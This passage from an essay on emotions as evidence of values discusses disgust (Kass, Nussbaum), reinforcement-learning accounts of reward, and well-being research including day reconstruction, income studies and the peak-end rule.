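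Recalcitrance also limits this kind of evidence. Suppose the passenger says the fear is silly and boards the plane to attend a sister's wedding. The fear would not show that they value avoiding aeroplanes more than seeing their sister. Unlike Rafael, the reluctant football fan, the passenger disowns the emotion, so it fails Scheffler's test of fittingness.

### Disgust

In 1997, after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that human cloning should be banned. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. His examples included father-daughter incest and eating human flesh. He doubted that any argument could fully account for the horror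 of such acts, and he thought that people who demanded one before condemning them had missed something.

Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is about contamination and reminders that we are animals who decay and die, which makes it a poor guide to whether an act harms anyone. She draws on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that people are reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces even when they know it is fudge. Societies have also projected disgust onto groups of people, including Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes, by associating them with slime, smells and disease. Nussbaum thinks indignation is a better basis for law, because it responds to a wrong or a harm, and other people can check whether one occurred.

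Nussbaum can reject disgust as a guide without rejecting emotions in general, because on her theory each emotion involves a claim that may be true or false. Kass's position is more difficult, because if some past repugnance was wise and some was prejudice, people need a way to tell which is which. The intensity of the feeling won't help, since opponents of interracial marriage could feel it as intensely as opponents of incest. For incest, people can point to a father's abuse of his child's dependence, which is a reason to condemn the act whether or not anyone feels disgusted. Kass could still be right that disgust sometimes draws attention to a wrong before anyone can explain it, but disgust would then be a reason to investigate cloning rather than to ban it.

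Disgust is better evidence of what a person values in some cases than in others. Three people might feel disgusted by human cloning for different reasons. One believes that children should come from the union of two parents, stands by the disgust on reflection, and would feel much the same about a clean and painless procedure. Another is reacting to a photograph of an embryo in a dish, and the feeling disappears when someone describes the procedure in words. The third is in a foul-smelling room, which may be influencing their reaction. Only the first person's disgust reveals a value, although all three might make the same face.

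People can also disown their disgust. A man who grew up hearing that gay couples were dirty may flinch when he sees two men kiss, feel ashamed of flinching, and vote for equal marriage. The flinch is good evidence of what he learned as a child, but his shame, which is also a momentary reaction, is better evidence of what he values now.

### Reward signals, goals and the questions people ask

If a reaction can reveal a value or merely an old habit, it would help to know where in the mind values are. Some philosophers have looked for an answer in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward to expect from each situation s. When it receives a reward r and moves to a new situation s′, it calculates the error in its estimate:

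δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

In the simplest version, it then adds δ to V(s). De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth 1. If the mouse expected nothing, and expects nothing more after the cheese, δ is 1 and the sound comes to predict a reward of 1. The next time, the cheese arrives as expected and δ is 0. The cheese is as rewarding as before, so δ reflects how surprising the cheese was rather than how much the mouse wants it.

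De Font-Reaulx considers two views of what reward corresponds to in people. It might be an innate signal that food, sex or injury produces. But then people would pursue science and love only as a means to more of this signal, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that generated it. Alternatively, reward might be the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But people presumably learn these goals, and learning already requires something to aim at.

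He himself proposes that reward signals are evidence of a further quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and pursue. They are evidence of basic value in the way that signals from the retina are evidence of distance. Someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories has revised the estimate by reasoning. A signal from the button would be misleading evidence, which a person could discount after learning where it came from.

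This resembles the perceptual theory of emotion, but de Font-Reaulx does not assume that values exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness in everything he does. We can explain Kurt's behaviour by what he values even if nothing in the world is holy. But the example also raises a problem for the analogy with perception. An illusion of distance is misleading because it misrepresents an actual distance. If there is no holiness, it is harder to say what would make Kurt's reward signals misleading.

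Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values are also present in how people divide up their options. Masha, the paper's example, grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Her feelings, choices and stated opinions are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that she could resolve this by changing either her habits of thought or her explicit values.

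Masha's question could instead be left over from her old values and no longer part of what she values. Aronowitz accepts this kind of explanation for a simple artificial agent whose designer works out the best way to divide up a maze from the rewards on offer. In people, however, the divisions also come from memory, language and culture, so nobody could derive them from current rewards. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. This shows that the divisions have independent sources, but not that they are values, since French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction. Masha's question is better evidence because it comes from a rule that once mattered to her, but it would be more convincing if she were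 also reluctant to give it up.

Even if these divisions are not values themselves, they affect which emotions a person has the chance to feel. Aronowitz describes Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double glazing and picks double because it is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would protect them much better, but he doesn't think to sort the windows by whether they have one. Hamza would feel no guilt in the shop, and an observer who relied on his reactions could easily conclude that he didn't care about birds.

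## Diary studies of feelings in daily life

An observer who followed Hamza everywhere for a fortnight, not just into the window shop, might see him stop to watch a heron or lose his temper with a neighbour's cat. Psychologists can rarely follow people around, so they ask participants to record their days, either by answering questions at intervals or by reconstructing the previous day from memory. In some of these studies, researchers also ask how worthwhile each activity was, or how satisfied participants are with their lives. The results show where people's feelings differ from their evaluations.

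### Two ways to record a day

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report where they are, what they are doing, who is with them and how they feel. Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis*, reviewed 162 studies and found that they typically sent five prompts a day for ten days. Nearly half sent prompts at partly random times, which makes it hard for participants to prepare.

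Because the questions are about the present, participants have little to remember. But the method misses most of what happens between prompts. Five prompts in sixteen waking hours leave gaps of about three hours, so the child's fall on the stairs would probably go unrecorded unless the parent was still upset at the next prompt.

Day reconstruction, which Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), covers a whole day in one sitting. Participants first divide the previous day into episodes and write a short diary of them. For each episode, they then record when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were and who was there, and rate how strongly they felt various emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). They write the diary before giving the ratings so that they recall last night's dinner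 rather than dinners in general. The original paper version takes 45 to 75 minutes, according to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*.

Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, combine the ratings into a score called net affect:

net affect = (average of 3 positive ratings) − (average of 6 negative ratings)

The positive items are happy, warm and enjoying myself. The negative ones are frustrated, depressed, hassled, angry, worried and criticised. Suppose the parent rates the chaotic dinner 3 for happy, 4 for warm and 2 for enjoying myself (these ratings are invented), which average 3. They rate it 5 for frustrated, 4 for hassled, 2 for angry, 1 for worried and 0 for depressed and criticised, which average 2. Net affect for the dinner is 3 − 2 = +1. If the dinner lasted an hour and a half-hour bedtime story had a net affect of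 +4, the duration-weighted average for the two is (60 × 1 + 30 × 4) / 90 = +2.

The dinner gets a positive score even though the parent's strongest feeling was frustration. This can easily happen because the formula averages six negative emotions, and people seldom feel all six at once. Kahneman and Krueger also propose a U-index (for "unpleasant"), which is the proportion of time people spend in episodes where their strongest feeling is negative. The dinner counts as unpleasant on that measure. But the U-index doesn't measure intensity, so an hour of mild worry counts as much as an hour of despair, as long as no pleasant feeling was stronger.

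### One day in the lives of 909 women

In the 2004 study, 909 employed women in Texas each reconstructed one day. HealthDay's *Experimental diaries give insight into well being* gives their average age as 38 and their average income as nearly $55,000. The table shows some of the results Kahneman and Krueger report.

| Activity | Women who did it | Net affect | Time mainly unpleasant (U-index) |
|---|---|---|---|
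| Intimate relations | 12% | 4.83 | 4% |
| Socialising after work | 49% | 4.15 | 7% |
| Relaxing | 77% | 3.96 | 8% |
| Praying or worship | 23% | 3.78 | 11% |
| Watching television | 75% | 3.65 | 10% |
| Cooking | 63% | 3.27 | 14% |
| Housework | 49% | 2.99 | 16% |
| Childcare | 36% | 2.99 | 20% |
| Evening commute | 63% | 2.77 | 21% |
| Working | 100% | 2.68 | 21% |
| Morning commute | 68% | 2.09 | 29% |

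Childcare came level with housework and well below television. But the women's strongest feeling was positive for about four-fifths of the time they spent on it, so it would be wrong to conclude that they disliked it. They also felt better in their children's company than the figure for childcare suggests. *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), a University of Michigan account of the study, ranks children as less enjoyable company than friends, relatives and partners, but more enjoyable than clients, co-workers and bosses. Company affected commuting too. Women who travelled with someone else felt about as good as they did over the day as a whole.

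The ranking doesn't compare the same women throughout. All of them worked that day, but only 36 per cent did any childcare, and those women may have differed from the others in age, sleep or money. Kahneman and Krueger acknowledge that people's activities depend on their preferences and circumstances. The table therefore can't show how a woman without children would feel during an evening of childcare, or how a mother would feel during an extra hour of television.

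Childcare and work rank much higher in surveys that ask people how much they enjoy each activity in general. Norbert Schwarz, one of the psychologists behind the 2004 study, explains that parents asked this question think of reading stories and going to the zoo, and forget the times they were trying to do something else. He adds that it sounds terrible to say you don't enjoy your children, but anyone can admit they "were a pain last night". Kahneman and Krueger therefore treat the general answers as biased in favour of childcare and work.

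They are right if the survey is meant to measure how the time felt. But they also suggest that the general question raises people's answers by reminding them that childcare and work are desirable parts of their lives. A researcher studying what people value would want to keep that influence, because it is part of what the researcher is trying to measure.

### How accurate is the cheaper method?

The 2004 study tested day reconstruction by comparing its results with those of earlier experience sampling. In both, people's tiredness fell until around noon, then rose until night. Women who usually slept less than seven hours reported more tiredness all day. Negative emotions were rare, as they are in experience sampling. The women reported some anger for 23 per cent of the time and some happiness for 95 per cent.

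These comparisons use averages over many people, and errors in individual accounts may cancel out. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether one woman's account of last night matches what she felt at the time. The averages could also agree if people based their ratings on general knowledge. People know that they tend to be tired at eleven at night, and could report it without remembering yesterday.

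*A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling* describes a stricter test, in which two studies used both methods to assess the same moments in the same people's lives. The methods agreed well on how people felt on average in each kind of situation. They agreed less consistently on which people felt better than others in a given situation. Agreement was quite low on how one person's feelings rose and fell from moment to moment. Preliminary evidence also suggested that expectations about how pleasant a situation would be influenced the reconstructed ratings more than the ratings made in the moment.

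Day reconstruction is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether people generally feel better watching television than doing housework, but not whether a particular parent felt worse at dinner than at bath time. An observer would need that kind of detail to infer a person's concerns from their reactions. Averaging makes the Texas ranking less vulnerable to this problem than any single woman's diary, but it won't remove the error if expectations influence everyone's ratings in the same direction.

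*Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) combined 59 studies that measured people's feelings at work and away from it on working days. Positive feelings were about the same in both settings. Negative feelings were stronger at work by 0.22 standard deviations, which is similar to the difference between watching television and playing board games. Work compared more favourably with the rest of the day in real-time reports than in day reconstruction. Biskup and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people looking back rely more on a general, mostly negative idea of work.

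The comparison uses different studies of different people, so something other than the method could explain the gap. Work does not always rate well in real-time reports either. Biskup and colleagues cite an experience-sampling study with about 1.5 million observations from 20,000 people, in which work ranked second lowest for happiness among 39 activities, above only being ill in bed.

### Pleasure and reward

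White and Dolan suspected that childcare ranked low because people had been asked only about feelings. For *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, they had 625 members of a German online panel reconstruct a day and rate each episode for pleasure and reward. The pleasure score was the average of happy and relaxed, minus the average of anxious, sad, frustrated and impatient for the episode to end. The reward score was the average of six other items: how focused, engaged and competent people felt, and whether the activity was worthwhile and meaningful, useful to others or helpful towards important goals.

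People found socialising, eating, reading, resting, exercise and television more pleasurable than time with children, but only work was significantly more rewarding. Television was pleasant but not very rewarding, work and housework were rewarding but not very pleasant, and commuting was low on both. What people were doing accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in reward but only 7 per cent in pleasure, so if we know that someone spent an hour with their child, we can predict how rewarding they found it more accurately than how pleasant they found it.

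White and Dolan found a correlation of only 0.16 between pleasure and reward across episodes, while Kreiss and Schnell's study of Austrian students found one of 0.44 between pleasantness and meaning. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different questions and White and Dolan's analysis kept only episodes with a single activity. In both studies, though, people's feelings during an activity were an unreliable guide to how worthwhile they thought it was.

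When participants rated their overall satisfaction with each episode, pleasure alone explained 39 per cent of the variation, and adding reward explained another 7 per cent. Reward therefore added some information, but satisfaction still depended mainly on how an episode felt. White and Dolan admit that people may also call an unpleasant activity rewarding to justify the time they have spent on it. An exhausted parent, for example, has a motive to believe that the evening was worthwhile. Being focused and engaged also raises the reward score, so someone absorbed in a video game could score fairly high even if they considered it a waste of time.

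Weighting the scores by duration changed some of the results. Work was less pleasurable than time with children before the weighting, but not afterwards, because episodes of work last longer. Longer episodes can raise the weighted score of almost any activity whose average score is above zero, as every activity's was in this study. The pleasure score lacks the true zero that total experienced utility requires. A score of zero means only that the positive and negative items average out, so a long and rather dull episode can outscore a short and delightful one without anyone having enjoyed it more.

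### Unemployment and temptation

Losing a job affects both what people do all day and how they feel while doing it. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2010) used day reconstruction to compare employed and unemployed people in Germany. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse during similar activities. But when the researchers weighted each activity by its duration, the two groups' average feelings over the day were about equally good.

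The two findings are compatible because employed people spend much of the day at work, which they don't particularly enjoy. In an invented example, an employed person spends eight hours at work with a net affect of 2 and eight hours on other things with a net affect of 4. An unemployed person spends all sixteen hours on other things, with a net affect of 3. Both average 3, although the unemployed person feels worse during every activity they both do.

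Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and they also feel worse when we compare like with like. The difference in feelings disappears when a researcher averages over the whole day, so the daily average alone would suggest that losing a job hardly matters. Feelings and evaluations therefore don't simply conflict among the unemployed. Because the study compared different people at one time, some of the difference in life satisfaction may have existed before anyone lost a job.

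Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues used experience sampling to study a more direct conflict, between what people want in the moment and their own goals. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), 205 adults carried devices for a week and reported 7,827 desires, such as wanting to eat, sleep or look at a screen. They rated how strong each desire was and how much it conflicted with their other goals, and reported whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

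Most desires caused little or no conflict. When a desire did conflict with a goal, people tended to resist it, with mixed success. So someone who wants a sandwich usually has no objection to eating one. The exceptions are hard for an observer to identify, since a dieter and a non-dieter may want cake equally strongly and both eat it. Hofmann's participants reported such conflicts because the questionnaire asked about them.

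Hofmann, Kotabe and Luhmann (2013), in *The Spoiled Pleasure of Giving in to Temptation*, found that people got less happiness from acting on desires that conflicted with their goals than from acting on other desires, and that guilt helped explain the difference. This supports the view that momentary feelings carry some information about values. A researcher who measured only the strength of desires would miss much of that information, and one who measured happiness but not guilt might miss it too.

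### Income

In the Texas study, the women's net affect over the day had a correlation of 0.38 with their life satisfaction. Some of their circumstances were more closely related to satisfaction than to affect, or the reverse. Household income (on a logarithmic scale) had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.06 with net affect. Constant pressure to work fast had a stronger negative correlation with net affect at work (−0.28) than with job satisfaction (−0.19). Sleep quality was about equally related to life satisfaction and net affect over the day.

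A single day is a small sample of a person's moods, which could make net affect look less closely related to income than it is. But Kahneman and Krueger found that net affect was slightly more stable over two weeks than life satisfaction was. Random error would also have weakened the link between net affect and sleep, and that link was as strong as the one between life satisfaction and sleep. So random error probably doesn't explain the whole difference in how closely the two measures are related to income, though the wording of the questions might.

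The best-known dispute about affect and life evaluation depended on such a difference in wording. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, stress and sadness for much of the previous day. Life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. Affect also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

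Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year*, found no such plateau in daily feelings. He collected about 1.7 million experience-sampling reports from 33,391 employed adults in the United States, who rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their average feeling rose with the logarithm of income about as steeply above $80,000 as below it. A plateau would have meant that life evaluation responded to something above $75,000 that daily feelings did not.

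Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with Barbara Mellers as a third author. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and examined how the whole distribution of happiness changed with income, whereas both had previously looked at averages. Among the least happy people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. It kept rising among happier people, and rose even faster at high incomes among the happiest. These patterns offset one another, so Killingsworth's average had followed a straight line.

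The yes-or-no questions had hidden much of this, because someone who already answers yes to a question about happiness when earning $80,000 cannot report being happier at $200,000. The three authors concluded that the 2010 survey could detect unhappiness but not distinguish degrees of happiness. It would have supported the narrower claim that more money stops reducing unhappiness beyond a certain point.

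Killingsworth later studied the very rich in *Money and Happiness* (2024) and found that they were more satisfied with their lives than people who merely had high incomes. That result concerns life evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the very rich also felt better from moment to moment.

The reanalysis removed the main reason for thinking that affect stops improving with income above a threshold. Affect and life evaluation both improve as income rises, although the Texas figures suggest that life evaluation is more closely related to income. None of these studies shows how much people value money. Someone might feel better with a higher income because they no longer lie awake worrying about the rent, and still rank wealth well below friendship. The correlations don't establish that the money improved anyone's mood, since good health or a cheerful temperament might help a person both earn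 more and feel better.

### Getting used to changes

People's evaluations of their lives often return to their earlier level after a major event. Kahneman and Krueger describe German women whose life satisfaction rose around the time they married and then returned to its previous level. In another study, people who developed a moderate disability became less satisfied with their lives but recovered fully within two years, while those with severe disabilities recovered only partly. Unemployment and chronic pain also seem to have lasting effects.

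One explanation, the hedonic treadmill, is that people's feelings return to normal. Another, which Kahneman and Krueger call an aspiration treadmill, is that people's feelings stay better or worse but their standards change, so someone who has become richer enjoys life more but also expects more, and gives the same rating as before. If this were the main explanation, circumstances should affect people's daily feelings more than their life evaluations. In the Texas data, income and marital status were instead more closely related to life evaluations. Divorced women were less satisfied with their lives than married women (a correlation of −0.12) but had slightly higher net affect (0.06). A study of dialysis patients found that their average mood was no different from that of a healthy comparison group, which also suggests that feelings themselves adapt.

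Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative than comparisons of divorced and married women, because they can show how people changed. *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 such publications, covering 65,911 people, on marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, re-employment, retirement and moving to a new place. Most of these events affected how people evaluated their lives more strongly and consistently than how they felt. The effects did not depend simply on whether people usually consider an event desirable.

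People can still care about things that no longer affect their mood. Kahneman and Krueger suggest that attention explains much of adaptation, because a new marriage or a new disability occupies a person's thoughts for much of the day at first, and less as it becomes familiar. A widow may feel as cheerful at lunch three years after her husband's death as she did before it, because she is thinking about the meal. Her cheerfulness accurately reflects her experience of lunch but is almost no evidence of how much she valued her husband. A question about her life as a whole is more likely to bring him to mind.

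Life evaluation also has problems as a standard. Kahneman and Krueger asked 218 women the same life-satisfaction question twice, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.59. They also describe experiments in which finding a dime on a photocopier, or being interviewed on a sunny day, raised people's reported satisfaction with life. Such effects may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) found no reliable effect of the weather in data from more than a million Americans.

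### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who take part in diary studies are seldom typical of the population. In Peeters and colleagues' review, only 6 of the 162 studies had representative samples, and about two-thirds recruited whoever was convenient. In the typical study, participants answered about 77 per cent of the prompts, and nearly half of the studies excluded people who answered too few. People's feelings when they miss a prompt may well differ from the feelings they report. A parent bathing a child will ignore the phone, and by the time they pick it up the child may be asleep and the parent calm. Being asked about one's feelings many times a day might also change them, though research on this is mixed.

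Those who do answer use the scales differently from one another. Kahneman and Krueger imagine Tim, who avoids superlatives and rates a strong emotion as 4, and Jim, who would rate the same feeling as 6. Such differences can distort net affect but not the U-index, which depends only on which of a person's own feelings is strongest. In White and Dolan's study, 45 per cent of the variation in pleasure was between people, and some of that reflects how they use numbers rather than how they feel. Comparing each person's ratings across occasions avoids much of this problem, but day reconstruction and experience sampling agree least on these within-person comparisons.

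Net affect also has the same main limitation as moment utility. Participants report how frustrated they were during dinner and who was there, but the standard questions don't ask what frustrated them. If the parent rated their frustration a 5 because work made them miss most of the meal, net affect would still count that rating against the time they spent with the child.

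## Experiments on how episodes are felt, remembered and chosen again

Diary researchers often weight people's ratings by duration, but people don't seem to do the same when they look back on an experience. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied this difference in experiments where they record how people feel during an episode, and later ask how good or bad it was or whether they would repeat it. The results show how far remembered utility departs from the sum of moment utility, and whether people's choices follow remembered utility or that sum.

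### The peak-end rule

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrast two ways of judging a past episode. A person could add up all its moments, as if replaying a film, or average a few of them, as if looking through some photographs. Someone who averages will show duration neglect, which means that the length of the episode has little or no effect of its own on their judgement. The peak-end rule is a simple version of the averaging account:

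remembered utility ≈ (most intense moment + final moment) / 2

The table applies it to three invented episodes in which a patient rates their pain at regular intervals.

| Pain ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 8 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 66 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 8, 8, 2, 2, 8, 8 | 36 | 6 | 8 |

Adding intervals at 7, 6 and 5 to the original six raises the sum from 48 to 66 but lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6.5. Under the peak-end rule, the patient will remember the longer episode as less painful, although it contains all the pain of the shorter one and more. The average also falls, because the added intervals are milder. To test whether people use the average or the peak and the end, a researcher needs episodes like the one with relief in the middle, where the relief lowers the average but leaves the peak-end score at 8.

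### Films and cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students plotless films, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some very unpleasant (an amputation). Each film had a version of about half a minute and another roughly three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each. While watching, the students moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

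The long versions of the unpleasant films raised average discomfort only from 55 to 65. Even this increase seems to have come from the students feeling worse as the films went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman took the peak and end ratings into account, the correlation between length and overall judgement was −0.02 for the unpleasant films and 0.06 for the pleasant ones. Students who saw the long version of a film of waves on a beach enjoyed it slightly less overall than those who saw the short version, although the average momentary rating stayed positive throughout. The students did notice the difference in length, and on average estimated that the long films lasted twice as long as the short ones.

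In a second study, 96 students ranked the films to help the researchers make the least unpleasant or most pleasant videotape for future participants. Length had a small effect on the rankings of unpleasant films, with a correlation of 0.24 for students who knew about the task beforehand and 0.12 for students who had to rank the films from memory. In Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein object that the students may have expected the researchers to decide how long each clip would be. Kahneman calls this a strained reading, because the instructions referred to the clips the students had just seen.

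These films are a poor test of which moments people use to judge an episode afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose films that produced steady feelings, so the peak, the end and the average were usually similar. For the unpleasant films, the peak and end ratings correlated at 0.91, and adding the end rating to the peak rating barely improved predictions.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The warming lowered their discomfort by an average of 2.65 points from about 8.3, on a scale from 0 to 14, so most of them were still uncomfortable at the end. The researchers varied which trial came first, and later gave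 each student a choice between more and less pain by asking which trial to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer trial. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most students also wrongly said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they knew that it had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choices. One student compared the durations after choosing and muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense. In a repeat of the experiment without the discomfort meter, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so rating the pain didn't cause the preference.

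This is strong evidence that people sometimes choose to repeat the more painful of two episodes. It is weaker evidence for the peak-end rule, because the longer trial also had lower average pain. Ariely and colleagues agree that such choices don't establish duration neglect by themselves. A student could have given some weight to the extra 30 seconds and more to the milder ending.

### Colonoscopies

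Medical procedures are longer than film clips, and patients have more at stake. In a study published in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman had 154 colonoscopy patients report their pain every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted from 4 minutes to over an hour. Kahneman and colleagues report that the pain at the worst and final moments together predicted how patients judged the procedure, immediately afterwards and a month later, while its duration had no significant effect. The doctors and nurses present also ignored duration when they judged how much each patient had suffered.

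Most of the patients had received drugs, and Ariely and Loewenstein point out that sedatives can disturb the sense of time. Kahneman replies that the drugs clearly hadn't removed the pain, since its peak averaged 7.7 out of 10, and that a prompt every minute would have helped patients keep track of time. He adds that duration had no apparent effect in the few patients who received no drugs.

In a later trial, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Neither the patients nor the staff knew in advance who would get the longer ending, and the patients never found out.

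| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the gentler ending remembered about 10 per cent less discomfort. They don't seem to have suffered more in total than patients who had the standard procedure. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 99 for the standard procedure and 97 for the extended one, which is a reasonable estimate because longer procedures were no more or less intense than shorter ones. The trial shows that a milder ending can improve a memory, but it doesn't repeat the cold-water result, in which people remembered the episode with more total pain as less painful.

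The effect on behaviour was uncertain. The difference in return rates over about five years of follow-up could easily be due to chance. But when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, reasons for the procedure and its findings, they estimated that the longer ending raised the odds of returning by 41 per cent, with a plausible range of 2 to 96 per cent.

### Two moments or a general impression?

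In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. They found a correlation of 0.581 between people's peak and end ratings and their later judgement of the whole experience, so the two moments account for about a third of the variation in those judgements. The peak and end predicted these judgements better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did, and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak and end did.

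That last result weakens the claim that people keep only the peak and the end of an experience in memory. If they did, the average should predict less well, because it includes many moments they had forgotten or ignored. The measures also overlap, because the peak and end are part of the average and an experience with a terrible peak is usually bad in other parts too. Someone who remembered a rough impression of the whole experience would therefore give answers that fit the peak-end rule quite well. Duration neglect is compatible with either account, since the average and the peak-end rule both ignore length.

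In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, average pain was the best predictor of remembered discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the peak, 0.40 for the middle three minutes and 0.33 for the last three. The average may have predicted better partly because it draws on many ratings, so random errors cancel out. That can't explain why the last three minutes predicted patients' memories no better than the middle three.

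Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, repeated an experiment that had helped to establish the peak-end rule and found another reason for caution. In the original, people read lists of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given at five-minute intervals. They judged the episode 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer list only adds discomfort. A combination of peak and end accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the average judgements. In the repeat, the peak-end rule again closely matched the group's average answers (a correlation of 0.84), but so did a simple average of each list (0.87). When Liersch and McKenzie analysed each participant separately, averaging all the ratings best described 59 per cent of participants, and the peak-end rule only 19 per cent. This shows that a rule can fit a group's average answers very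 well even when few people in the group use it. It doesn't show how people judge episodes from memory, because the participants had the whole list in front of them.

Some researchers doubt that endings have any special weight, because they reproduced results that seem to show an effect of endings but also found evidence that other processes were responsible. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. People who believed they wouldn't meet again judged the relationship largely by how they had felt in the last session, but people who expected to continue another day did not. The last session came at the same point for everyone, which suggests that it mattered because it seemed to be the end of the relationship.

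In nine studies with 569 people, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024, *First impressions or good endings?*) found that preferences depended on when in an experience the rewards came and when the researchers asked people to evaluate it.

The peak-end rule has done less well with some pleasant experiences. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. By the rule, a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one should satisfy people less than the very desirable gift alone, but the experiments did not reproduce this pattern. Simon Kemp and colleagues (2008) found that the rule was not an especially good predictor of how happy people remembered being on holiday. Their happiness on the most memorable or unusual day was a better predictor. This fits Fredrickson's suggestion, in a review of the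 research, that moments with personal meaning will dominate people's evaluations. A person may remember a holiday chiefly for the afternoon when an old friend confided in them, even if they had felt happier on the beach.

### When people take duration into account

People can usually take duration into account when they have a reason to. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, suspected that duration neglect arises partly from how researchers ask their questions. If a friend asks how painful your colonoscopy was, you would normally describe the worst part, and the friend would ask separately how long it took. Participants may follow the same convention when they rate an experience. In four studies, they found that people paid more attention to duration when the way of answering relied less on such conventions. For example, duration clearly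 affected how much money participants said they would need to accept a pain again.

Kahneman doubts that this tells us much about ordinary life. Ariely and Loewenstein gave each participant many episodes of different lengths, which draws attention to length and suggests that it should matter, but most people judge their experiences one at a time. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that people often compare familiar options that differ in duration, such as routes home or times to go to the supermarket.

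*Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) helps to explain both positions. It argues that people who judge an episode by itself usually ignore its duration because they have nothing to compare it with, but that familiar experiences provide a comparison. For example, regular commuters know that 50 minutes is a bad journey home, while few patients know whether 27 minutes is long for a colonoscopy.

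People can also take duration into account when it is easier to see. Liersch and McKenzie showed some people the lists of discomfort ratings as bar charts that always had room for ten bars. These people rated longer episodes as worse, whereas people who saw numbers largely ignored length. When the researchers removed the empty space after the last bar, so that each chart's width matched the episode's length, people partly neglected duration again. They had apparently been judging how much of the chart was shaded rather than adding up the discomfort. The fixed-width chart brought their answers closer to total discomfort, but this doesn't show that they thought the total was the right measure.

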